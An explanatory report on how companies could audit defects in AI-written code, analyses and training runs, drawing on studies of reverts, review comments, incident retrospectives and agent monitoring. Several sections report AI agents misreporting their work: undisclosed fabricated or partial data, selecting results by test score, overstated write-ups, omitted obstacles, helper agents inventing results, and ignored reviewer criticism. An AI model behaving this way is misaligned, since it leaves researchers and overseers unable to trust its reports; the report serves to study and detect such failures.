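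In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Since no patch can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts cleared every blocker. The scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks, so comparing them with METR's acceptance rates can't measure progress. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

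Cognition also reports no score for the human patches that the projects merged. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the merged one, and its checks often found edge cases that the original developers had missed. Some of the merged code would therefore probably fail the blockers too. Until somebody grades that code the same way, nobody can tell how much of the models' failure rate comes from weaknesses in their code and how much from criteria stricter than the projects' own reviews.

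## What companies' own records show: reverts, incidents and interventions

METR had to recruit and pay maintainers to judge fewer than 350 patches. A software company gets some evidence about defects almost for free, because its everyday tools already record when engineers correct an agent, comment on or undo a change, or report an outage. These records capture defects found at different stages, and each misses some.

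| Record | When somebody notices the problem | Defects it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention in an agent's session | Before review | Those that the person directing the agent overlooks |
| Review comment | During review | Those that get past review |
| Revert (a change that undoes an earlier one) | After the merge, before or after production use begins | Those that nobody notices, or that engineers repair with a new change |
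| Incident | After production use has begun | Those that cause no visible disruption |

### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer opened 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

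To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they first used an AI tool, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when developers first used AI, and by almost half at the level of use they had reached by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for everyone at once, so the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused.

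Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

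Reverts, which undo earlier code changes, fell slightly as a share of pull requests, even though the large drop in human scrutiny could have let more faulty code through.

This result is weaker than it sounds, partly because the researchers measured the share of pull requests that were themselves reverts, not the share that were later reverted. Suppose engineers merge 1,000 changes in March and 1,500 in May, and always revert 2% of each month's changes two months later. In May, reverts will make up 20 of the 1,500 changes, or 1.3%, so rapid growth makes the code look more reliable than it is. Following each month's changes for the same length of time would avoid this.

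The measure causes a bigger problem in comparisons between developers. If Ana's AI-written change breaks something and Ben undoes it, the revert goes on Ben's record. In a study by He and colleagues, the share of reverts among a developer's own pull requests did not rise after the developer adopted AI, but that is weak evidence of how often colleagues had to undo the developer's work. AI-authored pull requests were also less likely than others to be reverts. That result is about who writes reverts, so it isn't evidence that AI-written code is safer.

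Revert counts also leave out defects that engineers repair with a new change, which is often easier than reverting once other work depends on the faulty code. By the study's estimates, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Some of these fixes may have repaired new AI-written code and others may have cleared an old backlog, but the researchers couldn't tell which without data from the company's issue tracker.

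They did test whether authors tended to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix in the same repository within one or two weeks, and found no sign of it. The test misses fixes by colleagues and bugs that take longer to surface. In the invented record of the leaked maths problems, a colleague found the leak after 24 days, so the test would have missed it for both reasons.

Reverts aren't graded by severity either. Reverting a misspelt button label counts the same as reverting the code that leaked the maths problems. Reverting that code also wouldn't repair the damage, because the company would still have a model trained on leaked data and later experiments based on its score. Some reverts remove good code, for example when a feature launches too early.

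He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. Their interpretation seems right for defects that quickly break a product, since a large increase in those would probably have produced more reverts. The study offers almost no reassurance about errors in research code that cause no obvious failure. It does show that a company can move much of its review from people to AI without a visible change in its revert rate, so a steady revert rate is poor evidence that the level of human oversight is unchanged.

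### More comments per change, fewer per line

Review comments are far more common than reverts and come earlier. He et al. compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June 2025 goal, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, but did not go through more rounds of review. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

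The open-source data from Bodkin and colleagues seem to show the opposite. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the rest. The share of pull requests that people reviewed was also lower for AI-assisted ones, typically by about eight percentage points.

Part of the disagreement may come from whether studies count comments per line or per pull request. An 80-line change with three comments has more comments than a 40-line change with two, but 25% fewer per line. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-authored pull request had 66 changed lines, and the median for the others was 41. Counting per line will therefore tend to make reviewers of AI-written code look less attentive than counting per pull request does. Open-source volunteers may also behave differently from employees.

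Whichever unit a company chooses, some review comments will not be about defects. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests into twelve themes. Reviewers often wrote about documentation, refactoring and code style as well as whether the code worked. A company could get closer to a defect count by including only comments that the author must resolve before merging. But that number would also rise if reviewers became more suspicious of AI-written code, even if the code had not changed.

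An absence of comments is just as hard to interpret. Auditors could sample more heavily from changes that people approved without comment or never reviewed, to find out whether those changes contain more escaped defects than the ones people discussed.

### Why incidents can't give a defect rate

Incidents, such as outages or features that stop working, are usually the best-documented software failures, because engineers have to find the cause of an incident to end it and many companies write up what happened. Their severity is also easier to grade because the harm has actually occurred.

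Anthropic used records of past claude.ai incidents to test its automated reviewer and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. These bugs had all reached production despite any checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them would have been a real improvement. Other data would be needed to estimate how many defects the codebase contains or how often the reviewer is wrong.

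Suppose engineers merged 100,000 changes, and 30 of them contained bugs that later caused incidents. In a retrospective test, the reviewer catches ten of the 30. The other 99,970 changes might contain 100 defects that caused no incident, or 5,000. The test would give the same result either way because nobody examined those changes.

The company also cannot work out what share of all defects the reviewer catches, because incidents overrepresent defects that cause obvious trouble, and quiet ones may be harder to spot. If the reviewer catches a third of the obvious defects and a tenth of the quiet ones, and quiet ones are nine times as common, it catches only about 12% overall.

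The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly flags. The company has to run the reviewer on sound changes to measure it, and a set of changes that caused incidents contains none. A reviewer that flags 1% of the other 99,970 changes would produce about 100 extra flags for every incident bug it catches. One that flags 20% would produce about 2,000, and engineers would soon stop reading them. Both reviewers would catch a third of the incident bugs in the retrospective. Saying that a reviewer "would have caught" a bug therefore means assuming that somebody would have noticed the right comment among the others and acted on it.

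Anthropic says the engineers who wrote the faulty code are among the best in the world at building such systems, and that Claude now catches mistakes they missed. The retrospective therefore seems to test an AI reviewer mainly on human mistakes. The same reviewer might do worse on code that Claude wrote, because a model may miss the same problems when reviewing code as when writing it.

A random sample would supply most of the missing information. The company could run the reviewer on 300 randomly chosen changes with no known incident and have people judge every flag. If the reviewer flags 30 changes and people confirm a defect in six, the other 24 are false alarms, or 8% of the sample. The six confirmed defects show that at least 2% of the sample was defective. To estimate the full defect rate, auditors would also have to read the changes that the reviewer did not flag.

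### Interventions and task success

Staff who work with agents often catch mistakes before there is anything to review. Anthropic reported in June that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year earlier, even on the most complex and open-ended tasks. It also had a Claude model judge coding sessions, counting a session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

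Anthropic treats these trends as evidence that Claude writes code that works. They probably are, given how large the change is and how much the models improved on other tests over the same period. But intervention and defect counts can also fall because people have stopped checking closely.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

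In November, OpenAI said that agents now complete 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This can't be compared with the September figure to show a trend, because the tasks are shorter and the 46% is a share of all tasks in that range, not just successful ones. For example, if agents succeed at 70 of 100 tasks but need help with 36 of those, then "more than half of successful tasks" involved an intervention, and agents completed 34% of all tasks unaided.

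The November results also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. An overall average would depend mostly on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. The same is true of an average from an audit, so auditors can treat different kinds of work as separate strata.

A successful task can still contain a serious defect. A classifier would very likely have recorded the session that produced the leaked maths problems as an unaided success, because the person best placed to correct the agent had forgotten to mention the reworded versions.

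OpenAI also left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of the September success rates. If 60 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate would be 75%, but the true rate could be from 60% to 80%. Excluding uncertain tasks is reasonable for following a trend, but they may be the most interesting tasks for an audit, because research often goes wrong in ways that nobody can judge from the session alone.

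### Monitoring what agents do

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises figures on how Anthropic oversees its agents, taken from the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. One system checks each action before an agent takes it, and blocks or changes those that look dangerous. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that this system had blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly one in 47,000, which amounts to more than 20,000 blocked actions that month.

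A second system examines what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people read the 50 or so with the highest priority.

These monitoring systems look for dangerous actions, which are mostly a different problem from defects. They should raise an alarm when an agent deletes files it has no right to touch, but they aren't designed to stop an agent from writing a faulty data split, because that is ordinary work within its permissions.

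Even the block rate for dangerous actions depends on how well and how widely the company looks for them, just as a defect count does. OpenAI expanded its monitoring coverage in the summer of 2026, after a security incident led it to pause some training. Such an expansion can raise the number of alarms even if the agents behave as before.

The 50 transcripts that people read each week are the ones that look worst, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the other 99,950 contain a real problem. If Anthropic also read 50 a week chosen at random from everything agents did, it would have about 650 in a quarter. That is slightly more than the 600 pull requests in the worked audit, and enough to estimate how common ordinary defects are. It is far too few to find rare sabotage, because by the rule of three, finding none in 650 would still be consistent with a rate of nearly one in 200.

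### No published random sample

None of these figures comes from auditors checking a random sample of R&D outputs for defects and grading each defect by its severity and the stage at which it was found. Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures from June to November 2026 also don't link each output's review to its defects, as Metric #9 would. Either company may hold such data privately.

According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 to measure how far AI has automated its research. It organised the tasks into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work AI does. Auditors could use the same categories to decide which kinds of output to sample. They would still have to find the code, analysis or log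 that each task produced, and they would miss any work that wasn't recorded.

### What an outside evaluator could check

A company that audits itself also decides how to describe the result, and Anthropic described its AI speedup differently in the public and private versions of its August 2026 risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

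The public sentence was consistent with that number but gave readers a different impression. This mattered because the company had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models' catastrophic risks were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A defect audit could have the same problem. "Fewer than 5% of outputs had a serious defect" would be true even if the rate were 4.9%, so the company should publish the estimate and its margin of error.

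An outsider can also judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

METR had more access for its November assessment of how fast Anthropic is progressing. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. However, METR could not freely search Anthropic's internal systems or use its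 unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR did not set out to measure how many defects get past review, but its project suggests how much work an outside defect audit would take. The project used two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours. The worked audit of 20,000 pull requests needed 900 one-hour readings, so a team of that size could do one quarter's audit and little else.

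The audit would be cheaper if the company did it and outsiders verified it. The outsiders would first check the list of outputs, because a company can get a flattering result by leaving its riskiest work off the list. For code, they can compare the list with the version-control system, which records every merge. Data analyses are harder to check, since a researcher may have run a script once and never registered it. Logs of computing use could reveal some of the missing analyses.

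Once the company has finalized the list, the evaluators should choose the random numbers that determine the sample. If the company drew the sample itself, it could redraw until it liked the result, and no outsider could tell. The evaluators can also check discovery dates against the timestamps of commits, bug reports and review comments.

The evaluators would then re-read part of the sample. In the worked audit, 12 of 300 high-risk pull requests had a serious escaped defect. Suppose the company reports only six of them and labels the other 294 requests clean. Evaluators who re-read 100 of those 294 at random have a 92% chance of drawing at least one of the six hidden cases. If a single reader notices about three-quarters of serious defects, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 83%.

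Honest auditors miss defects, and in the worked audit they probably missed about one, so finding one such defect would not prove that the company had hidden anything. Finding several would be much more suspicious, particularly if the company's auditors had written them down and somebody had later removed them or lowered their severity. To check for that, evaluators need the auditors' original notes as well as the final table.

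Re-reading also takes knowledge that outsiders may not have. A visiting engineer can see that a script drops failed runs from an average, but may not know that the team normally counts them as zero. Evaluators could ask the researchers who requested the work, but those researchers might be reluctant to admit they approved a mistake. Evaluators would also need the raw data behind each output, which is more sensitive than the code and requires wider access than METR had.

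Anthropic said in its September post that it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It said the evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics such as those in the post. A defect audit would fit that role.

The terms evaluators agree to beforehand determine what they may publish. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could see that most of the key evidence was missing, though they couldn't judge that evidence themselves.

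A defect audit could have stricter terms. Before anyone draws the sample, the company could agree to let the evaluators publish the number of outputs, the sample size, and the defect counts by severity and discovery stage, whatever the results. The company could still redact descriptions of individual defects, which might expose a research method or a security weakness.

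## Auditing AI-run data analyses and experiments

Reverts, outage reports and merge records mostly concern code. An error in a data analysis can go unrecorded in all of them, because nobody deploys an analysis or rolls it back. People read its conclusion and use it to plan the next experiment.

An analysis is also harder to test than a program. Someone who writes a sorting function knows what a sorted list looks like, so a test can compare the function's output with the right answer. A researcher asks for an analysis because nobody knows the answer yet. If the script finishes and prints 71.3%, the only quick check is whether that number seems plausible. Researchers usually recheck a surprising number, but they may not recheck a wrong one that matches their hopes.

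### Six kinds of defect

Suppose a team asks an agent whether a new filter for training data makes models better at answering yes-or-no medical questions. The agent trains models with and without the filter, tests them and writes a one-page report. It could make any of the following mistakes without triggering an error message.

| Defect | Example | Where an auditor could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled data | The agent sorts the file of questions but not the file of answers, then matches them by row number. | Code and data |
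| Leakage | The agent looks at the test questions while designing the filter, so the filter favours documents that contain the answers. | Log of the agent's session |
| Wrong metric | Nine in ten correct answers are "no". The agent reports plain accuracy, on which a model that always answers "no" scores 90%. | Data and report |
| Selective reporting | The agent tests eight versions of the filter and reports only the best one. | Record of all runs |
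| Unsupported conclusion | The agent tests one small model and writes that the filter works for models of any size. | Report, compared with the results |
| Undisclosed obstacle | The file with this year's questions is missing. The agent uses last year's and doesn't mention it. | Log of the agent's session |

Rerunning the code won't reveal all of these. Suppose none of the eight filters has any effect, and each comparison independently has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If the agent reports only that one, an auditor who repeats the run with the same settings and random numbers will get the same score, and the only evidence of the problem will be the seven unreported runs.

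### How scientists checked statements by Kosmos

Kosmos is an AI system that takes a dataset and a research goal, spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and searching the literature, and then writes reports. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) assume in *Kosmos* that an expert needs two hours for each analysis. At that rate, redoing the analyses from an average run would take 332 hours, or almost two months of full-time work.

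They checked a sample of statements instead. They chose three reports that they considered representative, took 102 statements from them, and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists could read the report but not the code or papers behind the statements, so they had to reach their own answer. What they did depended on the type of statement. (The counts below follow from the published percentages.)

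| Type of statement | What the scientist did | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis independently | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Looked for support in published research | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis | Judged whether the interpretation was reasonable, assuming that the results behind it were correct | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

In one refuted analysis, Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between carnosine, a small molecule, and a type of fat in the brains of mice that researchers had kept warm during an experiment. The scientist who repeated the analysis found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance, and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice.

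One of Kosmos's syntheses was refuted because of how it interpreted undisputed numbers. The share of a particular fat was 31.0% in cooled mice and 30.0% in warm ones, and Kosmos interpreted the difference as a way for the brain to adapt to cold. A scientist objected that untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%, and that such a small change might have no effect on the brain. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos often interprets results badly because it confuses statistical significance with scientific value.

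The synthesis figure is rough, since 11 of 19 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 36% to 77%. It also excludes errors in the underlying results, which the scientists assumed were correct. If each interpretation depends on one data analysis and the two kinds of error are independent, about half of the interpretations (0.855 × 0.579) are both reasonable and based on a correct result.

Two other choices may have made Kosmos look better. When a scientist was unsure about a statement because it was badly formed, the researchers clarified it and asked again, but an ordinary reader of the report would see only the unclear version. The company that makes Kosmos also ran the evaluation and chose the three reports.

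At least one defect was found before the final reports. In the instructions for a dataset on solar cells, the researchers warned Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated a measure of the cells' performance, and told it to prefer the values in a summary table. An audit of only the finished report would not count that mistake.

### Sampling statements instead of reports

Mitchener and colleagues count three or four stories of discovery in a Kosmos report, each with about 25 claims. If every claim independently had a 79.4% chance of being right, a 25-claim story would have only a 0.3% chance of containing no errors, so an auditor who counted defective stories would find that nearly all stories had an error. If accuracy per claim then rose to 95%, about 72% of stories would still have an error. The share of defective stories would fall only modestly, although the agent would be making only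 a quarter as many errors.

Counting statements shows such progress more clearly, but it gives a wrong group size in a footnote the same weight as a wrong main conclusion. Padding also inflates the score. If five of a report's 25 statements are wrong, its accuracy is 80%, and adding 25 true but trivial statements raises that to 90%. Auditors can avoid these problems by always checking the main conclusion, reporting that result separately, and grading every error by severity.

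Errors in the same report often have a common cause. One mixed-up file may spoil eight statements, which counts as eight errors in an audit of statements but one defective report in an audit of reports. So 102 statements from three reports provide less information than 102 statements from 102 reports. With 34 statements per report and a correlation of 0.05 between statements in the same report, the 102 statements provide about as much information as 102/(1 + 33 × 0.05), or 38, independent ones. A company with hundreds of reports would learn more by drawing many of them at random and checking a few statements in each.

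Auditors can't find omissions by checking a report's statements, however many they check. If an agent discards seven of eight runs and doesn't mention them, the report contains no false statement about those runs to sample.

### Detecting flaws with and without the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied how much auditors miss if they see only the finished paper. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can carry out a machine-learning project from idea to written paper. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task: developing a program that sorts strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule.

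One of the four flaws they looked for was choosing easy benchmarks. The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets and were shown the best score so far on each. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it was shown the scores, and 18% when it wasn't. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of runs, whatever their difficulty.

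To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues deliberately made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong. A program that trained and tested correctly could then score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data. Neither system had trained on it, but The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs, three times with a perfect score. In these runs it had often used only part of the data or made up new data, and it sometimes failed to disclose these changes. Agent Laboratory used partial data in one run and made up data in another, and disclosed neither in its papers.

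The researchers found no sign that the systems deliberately picked flattering metrics. When the instructions offered two equally valid metrics, Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which was listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes used different metrics instead.

The last flaw was choosing which result to report by looking at test scores, which makes the reported score too optimistic. Each system chose among five experiments. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing that experiment. The AI Scientist v2 chose it in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share fell from 78.5% to 43.5%.

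Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects for each flaw, half of them with the flaw, and had a Gemini model audit them. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Flaw | Auditor's accuracy with the paper alone | With the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
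| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The exact figures apply only to this auditor, a model from mid-2025. The researchers planted some of the flaws because leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. But the main reason for the gap should hold for any auditor, human or AI, because no one can learn about a discarded run from a paper that doesn't mention it.

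Even with the logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If ten of 100 analyses had a given flaw, it would flag about eight of those ten and 27 sound ones. People would have to check about 35 analyses to find the eight flawed ones, so such a tool could help them decide what to read first but could not replace them.

### Records an organisation has to keep

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-generated research. Auditors inside a company need the same material. Because they pick analyses at random, the company has to save the logs and code for every eligible analysis before the sample is drawn.

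Auditors first need a record of the full request, including later corrections, because the defect may be in what the researcher asked for. They also need the data exactly as the agent received them. If the company saves only a link to a table that changes every night, an auditor who gets a different result a month later can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the table changed.

The company should save every run, with its settings, code and score, including runs that crashed or that the agent abandoned. For the medical filter, this would reveal the other seven versions. It should also record when each step happened. If the log shows that the agent opened the test questions before it settled on a filter, the auditor has a reason to look for leakage.

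Software outside the agent's control should write these records, because an agent's own summary of its work may omit an obstacle that its report also omits. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if a problem leaves no trace in the logs.

### Defects that reviewers found but agents did not fix

Good records and frequent reviews don't guarantee a sound result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public and asked the papers' authors to grade the answers. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resemble the data it was built for.

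The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had done almost all of the engineering themselves and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more convincing. An audit that only reran the code would probably have found little wrong.

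| Fault | Who found it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Helper agents invented or misreported results in five cases | The lead agent, which had instructions to check their work | During the project |
| A statistical error seemed to reverse one paper's main finding | The lead agent, in a spot check | During the project |
| The experiments relied on hand-picked examples | AI reviewers, then an original author | During the project and again after it |
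| The agent drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts | AI reviewers, then an original author | During the project and again after it |
| The agents stopped exploring too early and ignored instructions | Kirgis and colleagues, from the logs | After the project |

The first two faults never reached the final papers, but the next two did, even though AI reviewers had pointed them out. In the project on tables, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. An AI reviewer objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish this. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, later called the same inference "a huge leap". The agents typically responded to such criticism by adding caveats or narrowing their claims, and never started again with a better design. The AI reviewers also listed the serious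 problems among many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

In this case, an ordinary defect record would show that review caught the defect during the project, but not that the defect remained in the finished paper. The record therefore needs another field for whether the agent corrected the defect, disclosed it or left it alone. A company could then separate the defects its reviewers missed from those they caught but the agent ignored. Better reviewers would help with missed defects, but someone needs the authority to stop the project when the agent does nothing about a known one.

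It is unclear how good the AI reviewers were. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on that tool alone.

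The rejections don't provide a defect rate either. The original authors also criticised dense writing and a lack of new ideas, which can make a paper unpublishable without making it wrong. They may have been harsher than other reviewers because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already spent months on their own approaches. The sample is also only two papers, although Kirgis and colleagues saw most of the same faults when they repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol.

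### Overstated results and missing obstacles

Agents can also describe a correct result too favourably. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew the technique did better but didn't fully solve the task either.

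Epoch AI's researchers could recognise the overstatement after the agents had finished because they knew how much improvement was possible. Suppose a model scores 60% before training, 61.5% with the agent's technique and 70% with the human one. "Our technique improves the model" is true, but a reader who knows about the 70% would find the technique disappointing. A team that asks for something new often has no such figure. An auditor can still check the wording against the results by reading the tables first, writing a one-sentence conclusion, and only then reading the agent's. If the agent's sentence is much stronger, the auditor should look for evidence that justifies the difference.

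Omissions can increase even when a model improves in other ways. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, but a team that uses the models with its own software may not have those instructions.

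OpenAI found this problem through its own testing, but in daily work, the researcher who requested an analysis often doesn't know that a file was missing, so the omission can easily get past review. Auditors can look for it by listing the failed commands, missing files and substitutions in the session log, then checking whether the agent disclosed the ones that matter. Most failed commands are harmless, because agents often mistype a file name and correct it right away. The auditor needs to find the cases where the agent ended up doing something different from what the researcher asked for.

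### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors can also mistake a correct analysis for a defective one. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which experts had supplied with their own solutions. The researchers first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. When they consulted the experts again, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra had been right in all of these cases. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

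The researchers later found that two questions hadn't fully specified which conventions to use, so they accepted the alternatives the agents had chosen. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar problem with leading physics benchmarks. When experts regraded the results, they found faulty evaluations and showed that models were already close to the maximum score.

These experts were checking answers to problems they had supplied themselves, and each problem had a definite answer. An auditor who examines a stranger's data analysis will usually know less about it and may have to choose among several reasonable methods. Even a small false-alarm rate can then distort the result. Suppose 12 of 300 analyses have a serious defect, and auditors find all 12 but also wrongly flag 3% of the other 288. They will report about 21 defects, or 7% of the sample, when the true rate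 is 4%.

Some verdicts depend on how the auditor reads a single word. One scientist refuted Kosmos's statement that carnosine has "specialized" roles at the cell membrane, but admitted that this might be reading too much into the word and gave a second reason for the verdict. If a further check had reversed five of the 21 refutations, Kosmos's overall accuracy would have risen from 79% to 84%.

To reduce false alarms, auditors can write down the evidence for each serious defect and let the researcher who requested the analysis respond before a third person decides whether the defect is real. The company can publish the number of defects auditors first reported and the number the third person confirmed.

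Rechecking only the reported defects would bias the estimate downwards, because it removes false alarms without finding any defects that the auditors missed. The company should therefore also have someone recheck a random sample of the analyses that passed. Such rechecking was less important in Chandra and colleagues' test, because the numerical answers were hard to guess and an agent would rarely match a wrong solution by accident. But some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so an expert and an agent could have made the same mistake, which comparing their answers would not have revealed.

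## Auditing how training runs were monitored

A company may produce thousands of data analyses in a quarter but only a few large training runs, each lasting weeks. Auditors can't draw a random sample of 300 runs, so they have to sample within each one. Monitoring can require improvised fixes, and Chan and colleagues point to an example from Marin, a project that trains language models in public.

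### What the record contains

During training, a model repeatedly predicts pieces of text, and a program adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. The gradient gives the direction and size of each adjustment, and the learning rate scales that size. At intervals, the program saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the model's state from which training can resume.

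*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 graphics processors. Meta also released the logbook in which on-call engineers recorded problems and decisions. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes, quotes some of its entries. The course notes suggest the alert in the table, and the other examples come from OPT-175B.

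| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurements | Loss, gradient size, learning rate |
| Alerts | Time per training step has risen by more than 20% |
| Restarts | "Node failure at ~1950 steps" (a node is one machine in the cluster) |
| Configuration changes | Limit on gradient size: 1.0 before, 0.3 after |
| Notes and actions | "We need to swap out 68." |

People wrote the OPT-175B logbook. If an AI agent monitors the run instead, the record should also include every command the agent ran and the measurements it had read before each decision. The agent's notes are useful because, according to the course notes, curves don't show why somebody changed a setting or stopped a run. But the agent may leave a mistake out of its notes, so the auditor also needs the raw measurements.

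Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links many experiments to a discussion, a report with the measurements, and a short conclusion, such as "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." Readers who doubt a conclusion can check it against the curves in the report.

### How engineers noticed faults in two public runs

Hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart the OPT-175B training run manually at least 35 times in about two months. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times. Manual and automatic restarts together averaged about one every 14 hours. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint.

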